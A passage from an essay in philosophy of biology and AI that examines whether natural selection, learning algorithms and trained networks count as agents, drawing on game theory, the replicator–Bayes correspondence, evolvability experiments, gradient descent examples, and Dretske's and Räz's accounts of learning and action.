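Defectors leave more offspring, so they make up a larger share of the next generation. Repeating the calculation gives:

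| Generation | Share who cooperate | Cooperators' score | Defectors' score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

The same thing happens from any starting mixture. If *p* is the share who cooperate, cooperators score 3*p* and defectors score 1 + 4*p*, so defectors always score 1 + *p* more. The population average is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls as *p* falls. It is 3 when everyone cooperates and approaches 1 as cooperators disappear.

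This population moves steadily downhill on Wright's landscape, but Fisher's theorem still holds. In the first generation, the variance in fitness is 0.325, and dividing it by the average of 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.112. This is how much the average would have risen if the scores of cooperators and defectors had stayed at 2.7 and 4.6. But both types do worse with fewer cooperators to meet, which lowers the average by 0.187, for a net fall of 0.075. Selection caused the loss as well as the gain, because it made cooperators rarer.

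The outcome is also compatible with treating each organism as a fitness maximiser. Once everyone defects, an organism that switched to cooperating would leave zero offspring instead of one. Each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Birch notes that average fitness is rarely at its maximum at such an equilibrium. So every organism can behave like an agent pursuing fitness even when the population as a whole does not.

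The example rules out average fitness as a goal that selection reliably pursues. It does not rule out every goal, because agents can fail at what they are trying to do, as when a chess player loses. But a chess player who sees a plan failing will usually try another, whereas nothing in this population responds to the falling average. Defectors have an advantage whether or not the population as a whole is thriving.

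It is uninformative to say instead that the goal of selection is to spread whichever type leaves the most offspring. That simply describes what selection is, so any outcome would count as success. Selection does spread that type, at least when offspring resemble their parents, and as Sober points out, fitter traits can replace less fit ones without fitness increasing.

The biologist Andy Gardner argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) that Okasha's criticism of Fisher's theorem misses the theorem's purpose. Gardner uses the theorem to work out what biologists should treat as the agent and what its goal is, not to predict that organisms will be perfectly adapted. He concludes that the agent is the individual organism and the goal is its fitness. When relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction.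 A biologist can then work out which trait would be best for the organism and test predictions based on it, without assuming that any real organism has reached that optimum. This is a good defence of treating organisms as agents, but it doesn't support treating selection as one.

Gardner also allows a social group to count as an agent if there is little or no selection within it, as in a group of clones. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this condition is important. If organisms met only members of their own clone, cooperators would always score 3 and defectors 1, so cooperation would spread even though the scores in the table are the same. Whether a population appears to pursue its own good or its own harm can therefore depend on which organisms meet.

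Selection also does not clearly meet economists' requirement that a rational agent's choices be consistent. A population can contain three types such that A replaces B, B replaces C and C replaces A, as in rock, paper, scissors. If these replacements were choices, they would be circular, like those of the bird that fails the test of transitivity. Treating A among Bs as a different option from A among Cs could remove the inconsistency, but with enough freedom to redescribe the options, almost any sequence of events would count as consistent.

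### Selecting for one trait rather than another

A person can aim at one thing and not at another that always accompanies it. In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The flowers that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots. She selects for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind.

Natural selection also seems able to make this kind of distinction. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and biologists think animals evolved them because they pump. Philosophers would say that there was selection for pumping and that the noise was a free-rider. But if every heart that pumps also thumps, the survivors always have both traits. Fodor asked what could make it true that selection was for pumping and not for the noise.

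Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, certain claims about what would have happened must be true. For example, silent hearts that pumped would have spread, but noisy hearts that did not pump would not.
2. These claims could be true only if selection had a mind, like the grandmother, or if there were laws about which traits selection favours.
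3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so much on the circumstances.
5. Therefore it is false that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping.

Fodor wrote that selection "isn't an agent", and he regarded Mother Nature as a fiction. But someone who is certain that hearts evolved for pumping, and who agrees with Fodor that there are no laws, could reverse his argument and conclude that selection must have a mind.

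Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Pumping blood has this effect and making a noise does not, even if the two always occur together. No mind has to tell the traits apart, because they differ in their effects.

His illustration is a toy in which all the large balls are red, the medium ones are yellow and the small ones are green. It has several discs inside, with large holes in the top one and smaller holes in those below. When a child shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls stop in the middle and the green balls fall to the bottom. The toy has sorted the balls by colour as well as by size, but only size determined where they went, so a small red ball would have fallen to the bottom.

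Sober (2008) reports in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that Fodor granted that the toy sorts by one trait and not the other, but said that this is because we know how the mechanism works. Sober asks why there should not be mechanisms in nature that do the same. Fodor seems to have given up his claim that only a mind or a law could make the distinction.

One could also object that what the toy sorts for depends on its user, since someone sieving flour wants the small particles and someone panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that we can describe the toy as selecting for small balls or for large ones, depending on whether we treat the balls at the bottom or those at the top as the winners. Either way, it sorts by size and not by colour. We have no such choice in describing natural selection, because survival and reproduction determine which traits count as winning.

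Sober also rejects the premise that there are no laws. Fisher's account of the ratio of males to females is a general rule that predicts what would happen in populations that have never existed. Fodor's argument only requires rules that support such predictions, so Fisher's rule counts even though some philosophers would not call it a law because it is a mathematical truth. There can be laws of selection although what helps an organism depends on its circumstances, just as there are laws of gravity even though the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the position and mass of everything else.

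Biologists can also separate traits by experiment. If two genes always occur together in nature, researchers can disable one, then the other, and then both, and see which change affects reproduction. Although the researchers have minds, the difference they find existed before the experiment.

Sober's argument is stronger, since Fodor accepts that science can tell causes from correlations elsewhere. If you get tipsy on whisky with ice, you can find out whether the whisky or the ice is responsible by leaving one out. But Sober's reply also limits what we can infer about agency from "selection for". The toy sorts for size without trying to get the small balls to the bottom, and selection can likewise favour pumping without aiming at it.

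### Foresight and representation

An agent with beliefs and desires can act on what it expects to happen. Fred walks to the fridge because he thinks he will find a drink there. Selection depends on current differences in survival and reproduction, so a gene's usefulness in the next ice age does not help it spread now. If the gene is harmful in the meantime, it will probably disappear. For the same reason, selection alone can leave a population stuck on one of Wright's lower peaks. A hiker who can see a higher summit may walk down into the valley to reach it, but selection works against variants that are less fit than the rest of the population, even if they could lead to a higher peak.

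Some products of selection seem to prepare for the future. Desmond and Huneman describe bryozoans, small aquatic animals that grow defensive spines when they detect chemicals from sea slugs. In 1965 the biologist A. D. Bradshaw showed how such flexibility can be an advantage in a changing environment. A bryozoan that grows spines only when slugs are nearby does not waste resources on them the rest of the time. The animal responds to a sign of danger, but it can do so because earlier bryozoans with that ability survived earlier slugs. If a new predator gave off a chemical that bryozoans could not detect, nothing in the lineage would prepare them for it.

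A population's genes carry traces of what worked in its ancestors' environments, but that is not enough to make them representations of those environments. Tree rings also carry traces of past weather, and a tree does not use them to predict next summer's. Genes are more like instructions than tree rings are, since each bryozoan uses its own to build a body, but the population does not use them to work out which variants to produce next. Selection also has the mathematical form of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but a process can have that form without having beliefs.

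### Writing "no teleology" into the definition

Under a definition proposed in the journal *Biology & Philosophy* in 2024, a process counts as natural selection only if it involves variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, but no teleology. Teleology is explanation in terms of purposes.

There is good reason to want such a condition, because Lewontin's three conditions also hold when a breeder allows only long-legged dogs to have pups. Something has to distinguish such breeding from natural selection, and the breeder's purpose is an obvious candidate.

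The condition would also help to avoid a circular explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that Darwin's theory allows a purely causal account of teleology. We can say that wings are for flying because flying helped the ancestors of birds to reproduce. That explanation would achieve much less if selection had purposes of its own, since those would need explaining too.

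However, the condition needs careful wording, because organisms with purposes take part in natural selection. Animals choose mates and pursue prey, and their choices affect which of them reproduce. If any purpose broke the condition, much of animal evolution would not count as natural selection. A more plausible condition excludes only purposes that concern the direction of evolution itself. This would rule out a dog breeder's aim of changing the breed, but not a bird's choice of a bright mate. Some cases would still be borderline, such as what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people kept their best animals and bred from them without any plan to alter the breed.

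If we settled the wording, we would know that natural selection involves no teleology, but only because we had defined the term that way. Suppose a gamekeeper secretly feeds long-legged wolves because he wants the whole pack to have long legs. This may count as natural selection without the new condition, but not with it. The wolves' legs get longer either way, and we would have to look for the gamekeeper to find out whether anyone guided the change.

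The ordinary causes of birth and death can explain adaptation without a guide, which is the reason to think that no one guides evolution in the wild. Wallace wanted readers to see this, and it does not depend on a definition. The condition also would not settle whether there are purposes elsewhere in biology. Veit contrasts Dennett, who thinks that the living world is full of purposes, with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks that Darwin's theory leaves no room for them even in human affairs. Both could accept a definition on which the process of selection has no purposes.

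### A verdict for each criterion

| Criterion | Selection as a process | Population or lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agency | No | Weakly at best |
| Intelligent agency | No | Weakly at best |
| Rational agency | Not in general | Not in general |
| Intentional agency | No | No |
| Autonomy | No | No |
| Burge's primitive agency | No | No |

**Minimal agency.** Selection is not a thing that moves or produces an output. A population comes closer when its own make-up, such as its ratio of males to females, causes it to change. Whether the population itself is doing something in such cases depends on how much coordination we require, and animals that breed separately coordinate very little.

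**Intelligent agency.** A population can change in response to its surroundings, so it might count as an intelligent agent if we treat a change in its makeup as behaviour and the survival of some members as sensing. Both are very loose uses of the words. An ant colony or a group of clones has a better claim, because its members can share an interest in what the group does.

**Rational agency.** In models where fitnesses are fixed and the best type always spreads, one can describe selection as maximising a quantity. In a prisoner's dilemma, that quantity cannot be average fitness, because defectors spread even as average fitness falls. When types beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, no quantity can rise with every replacement. Selection therefore has rational agency only under special conditions, and even then only as a description.

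**Intentional agency.** Neither selection nor a lineage has beliefs, desires or intentions. Selection for a trait requires only that the trait cause better reproduction.

**Autonomy.** A lineage lasts only as long as its members reproduce, but this isn't self-maintenance, because selection can favour traits that drive the lineage extinct. Suppose that disease kills a third of the young in the prisoner's dilemma before they can breed. If everyone cooperated, each adult would still leave two surviving offspring on average, and the population would grow. Once everyone defects, each leaves about 0.67, and the population shrinks towards extinction. Defectors still do better than any cooperator as it shrinks. Selection here does nothing to keep the lineage going, whereas a starving bacterium changes its behaviour in ways that help keep it alive.

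**Burge's primitive agency.** Neither selection nor an ordinary population or lineage is a whole organism, as Burge's account requires.

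## What the shared mathematics of selection and learning shows

Natural selection does poorly on the usual criteria for agency, but its mathematics provides another argument for calling it an agent. The standard equation for selection is also an equation for learning from evidence. If a population learns, and learning is something agents do, then selection might be an agent.

### One rule for populations and beliefs

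Biologists describe selection among types that copy themselves with the replicator equation. Taken one generation at a time, it is:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

The long-legged wolves that started as a tenth of their population followed this rule, since 0.1 × 3 ÷ 2.1 is about 0.14. Statisticians use Bayes' rule to revise the probability of a hypothesis:

new probability = old probability × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall probability of the evidence

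Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, and 80 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B survive each day. The mean fitness is 0.6, so after one day A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, which is 0.667. Now suppose you pick one of two coins at random. One lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. If you toss your coin and get heads, the probability that you are holding the 80 per cent coin also rises from 0.5 to 0.667.

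| | Share of A, or probability of first coin | Share of B, or probability of second coin | Mean fitness, or overall probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After one day, or one head | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| After two days, or two heads | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 |

Harper matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). Each type's share of the population before selection corresponds to a hypothesis's probability before the evidence, the type's fitness to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and mean fitness to the overall probability of the evidence. Shalizi independently found the same correspondence in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009).

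Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. The fluctuation comes from the evidence. If the second toss gives tails, which has a probability of 0.2 for the first coin and 0.6 for the second, the probability of the first coin drops from 0.667 to 0.4. This is like a day of bad weather that kills mostly type A. There is no variation because Bayes' rule never adds a hypothesis. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, just as selection cannot spread a type that no individual carries.

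The correspondence still holds with mutation. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* shows that the 2017 paper's version of the rule, in which some offspring differ from their parents, matches Bayesian reasoning about something that may change between observations. If a tenth of each type's offspring turn into the other type, A's share after one day is 0.633 instead of 0.667. The same figure applies to the coin if there is a one in ten chance that someone swaps it for the other coin after the first toss.

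However, as Harper points out, the rule is not limited to biology. It also applies to things that do not learn, such as a lump of metal that starts with equal numbers of atoms of two radioactive isotopes. If 80 per cent of the first isotope and 40 per cent of the second remain after a year, the first makes up 0.667 of the remaining radioactive atoms after one year and 0.8 after two.

### Genes as players in a game

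Computer scientists have found a similar match with multiplicative weights, a method for choosing repeatedly among several options. The learner gives each option a weight and chooses it with a probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each weight by one plus the product of a constant and the option's payoff. With a constant of 0.1 and payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, the first option's probability rises from 0.5 to only 0.509. *Making the most of potential* shows that the rule becomes the replicator equation as the constant grows without limit.

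*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) uses multiplicative weights to describe evolution with sexual reproduction. In their model, the players are genes. Each gene's options are its versions, and the frequency of a version in the population is the probability that the gene plays it. All the players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism they build together. When differences in fitness are small, the standard equations of population genetics become those of this repeated game.

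Later work supports the match but not every conclusion people might draw from it. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, extended the result to a more general setting. But they rejected a claim by Chastain and colleagues about what the result implies for the population, and concluded that it guarantees only what would follow anyway from the population settling down. *Game changing mutation* adds that the 2014 paper does not show that the population settles down or that its fitness keeps rising.

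The match also makes it less clear what the learner is. In Harper's version it would be the whole population, but in the game it is each gene. Descriptions of the algorithm encourage talk of a learner. For example, *Making the most of potential* explains how the algorithm can be interpreted as "regretting" the weight it gave to options with below-average returns. For a gene, this means only that versions with below-average fitness become rarer.

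In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant uses learning theory to study what evolution could achieve in a reasonable time. He treats each genome as a rule for responding to circumstances and supposes that some ideal rule exists. Mutation produces variants of the current rule, and selection favours those that perform better overall. This is a restricted form of learning because selection depends only on overall performance, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm can use its errors on individual examples.

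The restriction makes some rules much harder to reach. Suppose that the ideal is to act only when an odd number of ten conditions hold, and that every combination of conditions is equally common. A rule that uses only nine of them is right exactly half the time, no better than a guess. Selection therefore has no partial success to build on, but a learner who can examine individual examples can work out the rule with simple algebra. Valiant's result makes the comparison with learning informative because it distinguishes what selection can learn from what it cannot.

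### Selection for the ability to evolve

Selection can change how organisms vary. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that this lets evolution learn from experience. Genes affect one another's activity, and these interactions influence what a mutation does to the body. Selection can strengthen or weaken the interactions, much as training changes the connections in a neural network. As a result, a population's past can affect which new forms mutation tends to produce.

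Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues tested the idea in simulations published in 2017. They evolved networks of genes in a series of environments, each of which favoured a different pattern made from the same underlying parts. Some populations became good only at producing the patterns that selection had already favoured. Others also readily produced new combinations of the parts, which would suit environments they had never encountered. Noise in the environment and a fitness penalty for each connection between genes both helped populations produce these new combinations. Engineers use similar methods to stop neural networks from memorising their training examples.

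The population generalises, so it learns in a richer sense than the replicator equation requires. But it can generalise only because the new environments have something in common with the old ones, and the researchers arranged that similarity.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, looked for a similar effect in living bacteria. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can grow as a type that makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of its liquid, or as one that does not. Each type creates conditions that favour the other. The researchers started each culture from a single cell type and gave it three or six days to produce the other type by mutation. If the new type appeared, they used one colony of it to start the next culture. If it did not, they declared that lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

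The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each. One population suffered a mass extinction. In two others, the successful lineages had lost genes for repairing DNA, so their mutation rates rose 300-fold or more across the whole genome. The fourth evolved a much more specific solution. Over 80 transitions, one gene came to account for 59 per cent of the switches between types, mostly by gaining or losing a sequence of seven DNA letters.

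An extra copy of this sequence disables the gene, which makes the cell produce cellulose, and losing the copy restores it. Repeated sequences are also easy to miscopy, so the extra copy makes the next switch more likely. The mutation rate at this spot eventually rose about 10,000-fold. Once lineages began switching this way, extinctions per transition fell from 26 per cent to 10 per cent. When the researchers required a switch every 24 hours from smaller cultures, some lineages accumulated up to 16 extra copies.

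Several of the earlier mutations spread because they increased the gene's activity, which restored the type of cell that the current culture favoured. As a side effect, the increased activity made the gene easier to miscopy, so it looks as if the bacteria were preparing for the next change. Barnett and colleagues call natural selection a blind process that can produce the appearance of foresight, and in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey similarly refers to "what appears to be 'foresight'".

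The result depended on selection among lineages as well as among cells. Barnett and colleagues admit that they had to set this up artificially, and that such strict conditions are probably rare in nature. If they had not replaced extinct lineages, all four populations would have died out early. They think disease-causing bacteria may face similar selection, because the immune system repeatedly kills those that fail to change. Many such bacteria do have easily mutated repeats of this kind. Still, the experiment resembles breeding in that people decided what counted as success and enforced it.

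The two ways the surviving populations adapted also suit different kinds of change. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, studied computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Changes to the set of mutations that had useful effects helped the programs readapt to environments they had met before, while higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new ones. A population can therefore retain something useful about its past, but it may handle a new challenge better by producing more variants.

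### Where the correspondence breaks down

The fitness of a type often depends on how common it is. For example, if *p* is A's share of the population, and A has fitness 2 − *p* and B has fitness 1 + *p*, each type does better when it is rare. If A starts at 90 per cent, it has fitness 1.1 and B has 1.9, so A falls to about 84 per cent and keeps falling towards half. The chance that a coin lands heads, by contrast, does not depend on how many people expect heads. Harper therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation, in which fitness does not depend on the rest of the population.

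Harper also proves that a population near a stable mixture moves closer to it every generation, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. In this example, the distance falls from 0.51 to 0.31 in the first generation. A marble in a bowl approaches the bottom just as reliably, so this movement is not enough to show that the even mixture is the population's goal.

Selection sometimes cannot be a case of Bayesian reasoning, even though the formulas look alike. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) considers two players and treats each strategy as a hypothesis about what the other player will do. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the other player's possible moves must add up to one. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection has a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the other player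 does, so the hypothesis for defection would have to give both moves a higher probability than the hypothesis for cooperation does. The two sets of probabilities could not then both add up to one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this problem arises in every two-player game with a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as another against every move. They can make the prisoner's dilemma fit Bayes' rule by replacing ordinary payoffs with logarithmic ones, but the model then describes a population in which cooperation spreads, not the original one in which defectors take over.

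Selection also has no stored objective. When an engineer trains a network to output 9, the program contains the number 9 and a formula for how far each output is from it. A population of wolves contains no such target or formula. A biologist can calculate the fitness of long-legged wolves by counting their pups, but the wolves would have the same number of pups if nobody counted. Bayesian reasoning does not need a stored objective either, but its hypotheses, unlike long-legged wolves, are claims about the world that can be true or false.

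Gradient descent also differs from selection in that it has no competing candidates. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight, the algorithm used the slope to calculate an increase from 2 to 2.18, without testing any other values. A method closer to natural selection would make copies of the network with weights of 1.8, 2 and 2.2, find that their squared errors were 12.96, 9 and 5.76, and make more copies of the one with the smallest error.

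*Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* shows that the replicator equation performs a version of gradient descent in which the distance between two populations depends on how their shares differ. But this process changes the make-up of a whole population, whereas ordinary training changes the weights of one network. A reader of the essay *Optimisation* objected on these grounds to its treatment of gradient descent as a selective process. Another replied that one can think of all the possible small steps as competing, with the slope determining which wins. The calculation can be described this way, but the losing steps never exist, unlike the wolves that lose in natural selection.

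### What a directing agent adds

Evolution can be faster when individuals also learn. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) models organisms that inherit a strategy for choosing their type at random. Suppose that each organism is equally likely to be A or B, and that A leaves twice as many offspring as B. Over many generations, about two-thirds of a survivor's ancestors will have been A. Survivors that learn from their ancestors' types can then raise their own probability of being A from 0.5 to 0.667.

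The same numbers now describe a change in each individual's strategy as well as in the population's make-up. The organisms need no information about their surroundings, because strategies that worked are already overrepresented in the record of surviving ancestors. In simulations, Nakashima and Kobayashi found that this rule reached the best strategy faster than random mutation did.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares evolution with and without an agent that directs it. In the model, each year is one of two kinds, and each individual chooses between two actions. Only those who choose the right action for that year reproduce. If everyone in a lineage makes the same choice, the lineage dies out the first year that choice is wrong. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the proportion choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds.

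The environment then changes, so that the best proportion choosing the first action rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already uses 0.6, and the rest still use 0.4. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting:

- **Darwinian:** nobody changes strategy, so the population adapts only as descendants of the rare individuals outnumber the others.
- **Lamarckian:** the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
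- **Agent-directed:** before this learning, the others generate one or more new variants of their strategy, and an evaluator keeps the best. Each variant closes a random part of the remaining gap, up to half.

Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by not having the best strategy. On average, the time needed to reduce this loss to 1 per cent of its initial value was:

| Mechanism | Generations |
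|---|---|
| Darwinian | About 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Agent-directed evolution is faster mainly because the model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, by an average of a quarter of the remaining gap. With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to compare, yet the time still falls from 22 generations to 6.2. Choosing the best of ten variants saves only another 2.3 generations. Random mutations can move in either direction, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much an agent would gain from trying them.

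The ranking of the three mechanisms also depends on how well individuals learn. With these numbers, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run than Darwinian evolution only if learning closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap in each generation.

The agent contributes by deciding how many variants to try. If trying them takes no resources, it should try as many as it can, because each one makes faster progress more likely. If trying them takes a lot of resources, it should stop when the resources needed for another variant would outweigh the time it saves. The agent does not need to know the best strategy, because the evaluator compares the variants.

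Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches this target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets it there faster. Selection can still correct the population, because individuals with the best strategy continue to leave more descendants on average, but this can take a long time. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.6, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that selection eventually removes the error at about a sixteenth of the rate in the original Darwinian case.

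The model makes the difference between direction and selection precise. In the model, agent-directed evolution has a target separate from reproductive success, so the target can be mistaken about which strategy the environment rewards. Darwinian evolution has no such target, so a population may adapt slowly or die out, but not because a mistaken target favoured the wrong strategy.

### From learning to agency

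The argument from learning to agency needs two premises:

1. Natural selection learns.
2. Whatever learns is an agent.

The isotopes show that following the replicator equation is not enough to establish the first premise. The simulations and the bacterial experiment support the premise better, because past selection changed how the populations responded to later conditions. If learning means only improvement that depends on past experience, evolution can learn.

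The second premise is harder to defend. Few people would call a spam filter an agent in any demanding sense, even though it can use Bayes' rule to improve as people mark messages as spam. It counts as an intelligent agent under the broad definition that includes thermostats, but a population meets even that definition only loosely.

*Optimisation* suggests a reason why learning and agency do not always occur together. A system may reliably achieve a result because predictions guide its behaviour, or because selection has favoured behaviour that produces that result. For example, a hacker can work out how to enter a secure computer before trying. Bacteria can achieve an equally impressive result without needing to expect anything, since they become resistant to a drug because the ones it kills leave no descendants.

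The essay argues that this difference matters in new conditions. Predictive systems can adjust their behaviour if they understand what has changed, whereas products of selection tend to repeat what used to work. Human tastes, for example, evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and now lead people to eat so much that they become ill. The simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues complicate this contrast, because selection can also produce systems that cope with new conditions. But these systems relied on structure shared with past environments, which selection had already exploited, rather than working out what a new environment would require.

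This is enough reason for anyone who thinks agency requires prediction to reject the second premise. It also explains why the bacteria in Barnett's experiment do not make selection an agent. Like the bryozoans' spines, their easily mutated DNA reflected past conditions rather than a forecast.

Those who think that agency comes in degrees can reply that prediction and selection are not so different. A chess player imagines several moves and rejects most of them, so one could describe planning as selection among ideas. Readers of *Optimisation* made this point, and *Optimisation* calls the distinction "not a perfect binary". On this view, evolution also tests possibilities, though in living organisms rather than in thought. It is slower and more wasteful than a person's planning, but it could still have a little of the agency that a person has.

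This reply makes the second premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. Evolution would be an agent only to a small degree, which is compatible with its having no beliefs, intentions or foresight. The comparison with chess also leaves out an important difference. The player's imagined moves represent moves on the board, and the player can reject a bad one without losing the game, whereas a mutant bacterium does not represent a possible bacterium, and selection removes it only when it dies or fails to reproduce.

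How much agency something has also depends on what we measure. A lineage scores poorly if we count layers of internal control, as Babcock and McShea do. If we measure how well something adapts to changed conditions over a long time, a lineage of bacteria would score higher than a thermostat.

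## Whether learning algorithms or the systems they train are agents

Unlike natural selection, machine learning has a target that somebody wrote down. The program that trains a network contains the right answers, or a rule for awarding points, and every adjustment to the network depends on them. This makes it easier to say what training would be aiming at, if it aimed at anything. But a written target does not by itself make the update rule or the training process an agent, and the trained system may pursue something else.

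### One step of gradient descent

In the earlier example, a network with a single weight should have turned an input of 3 into 9, and gradient descent moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. This rule takes a slope as input and outputs a change to the weight, so it reacts to the error much as a thermostat reacts to the cold.

Larger steps show how little the rule takes into account. If the weight moves by a fifth of the slope instead of a hundredth, training goes like this:

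| Step | Weight | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 61 |
| 2 | −3.76 | −11.28 | 411 |
| 3 | 20.58 | 61.73 | 2,780 |

The right weight is 3. Each step moves the weight towards 3 but overshoots, leaving it further away on the other side. The rule never compares the new error with the old one, so the error keeps growing for as long as the computer runs. Anything trying to reduce the error would at least have to register that the error was rising.

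Strictly speaking, the learning rule is a formula, which does nothing until a computer runs it. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) likewise limits his claims about artificial agents to particular systems that run an algorithm, not the algorithm itself.

### Whether training pursues its target

Engineers can prevent the runaway error by having the program undo any step that raises the error and try a step half as large. In the example, the program would reject the weight of 5.6 and try 3.8, which brings the squared error down from 9 to 5.76. The training process now detects a failure and responds by doing something different. It would also follow a change in its target, so if an engineer changed the correct answer from 9 to 12, the weight would move toward 4 instead of 3.

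This is enough for intelligent agency in the broad sense that includes thermostats. It also gives some meaning to the claim that training pursues low error, rather than merely being describable that way. The training program calculates the error and uses the result, whereas a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has no part that measures how far it has to go.

However, ordinary gradient descent lowers the error only by changing the model's weights. Replacing hard examples with easy ones or overwriting the file of correct answers would also lower it, but gradient descent does neither. A student who wanted a high mark by any means could consider both kinds of shortcut.

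It is also unclear where a training process begins and ends. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows a box labelled "agent", which sends out actions and receives rewards and observations. The program that calculates the reward is outside the box. A larger box around both would contain a system that evaluates its own performance. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on such a choice of reference frame. They apply this argument to the properties that Barandiaran and his co-authors thought essential to an agent.

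Agency can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. A passenger's speed is different relative to the train than relative to the ground, but there is a right answer in each case. Still, anyone who says that a training process pursues reward should specify what the process includes. In reinforcement learning it includes the network's actions, so the training process and the network overlap until the engineer switches the learning off.

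### Why Dretske thought that agents must learn

Dretske, whose captive rat illustrated minimal agency, had a more demanding account of action. He thought that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning could put thought in charge. On Butlin's summary, a piece of behaviour is an action if it comes about in the following way:

- The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its environment.
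- The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at things as it explores, finds that red pellets taste good, and forms a connection between that visual state and pecking. The connection would not have formed if the state had not been correlated with red pellets. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

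Evolution can produce a similar arrangement without any learning. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must track the season. But each plant inherits the connection between season and colour from ancestors in which it proved useful, and the plant's own internal states do not help to form it. A gilia grown indoors under misleading light would still develop the same connection, whereas a bird raised among foul-tasting red pellets would learn to avoid them.

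According to Dretske, selection does not explain an individual's behaviour in the way that learning does. If a choir auditions its singers, the auditions explain why it is full of people who can sing, but they don't explain how any one member came to sing well. Her lessons would explain that. Similarly, selection explains why a meadow is full of plants that change colour on time, but what an individual plant's states indicate played no part in making it a plant that does so.

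Dennett objected that it is not clear why learning should matter so much, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connections. One answer is that if learning were not required, thermostats and plants would count as agents. Butlin admits that this answer is unsatisfying, and it will not persuade anyone who already accepts thermostats as agents.

The philosopher Tim Räz (2016) offers a better reason in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. An agent must control what it does, which Räz takes to mean that the mechanism behind the action belongs to the agent. A mechanism comes to belong to a system through learning, because the designers give up control over the details and the system's own experience determines them.

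Räz's example is a program that plays a defender in a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one place to the left or right, and the defender must move the same way to block it. At the start, the arrows mean nothing to the defender. Each arrow sets off a random walk through the defender's network of remembered episodes, which ends in a move. If the move succeeds, the steps that led to it become more likely next time. The designers wrote the learning rule but did not decide what a left arrow would mean to the defender. If the attacker had used the arrows the other way round, the same program would have learned the opposite response.

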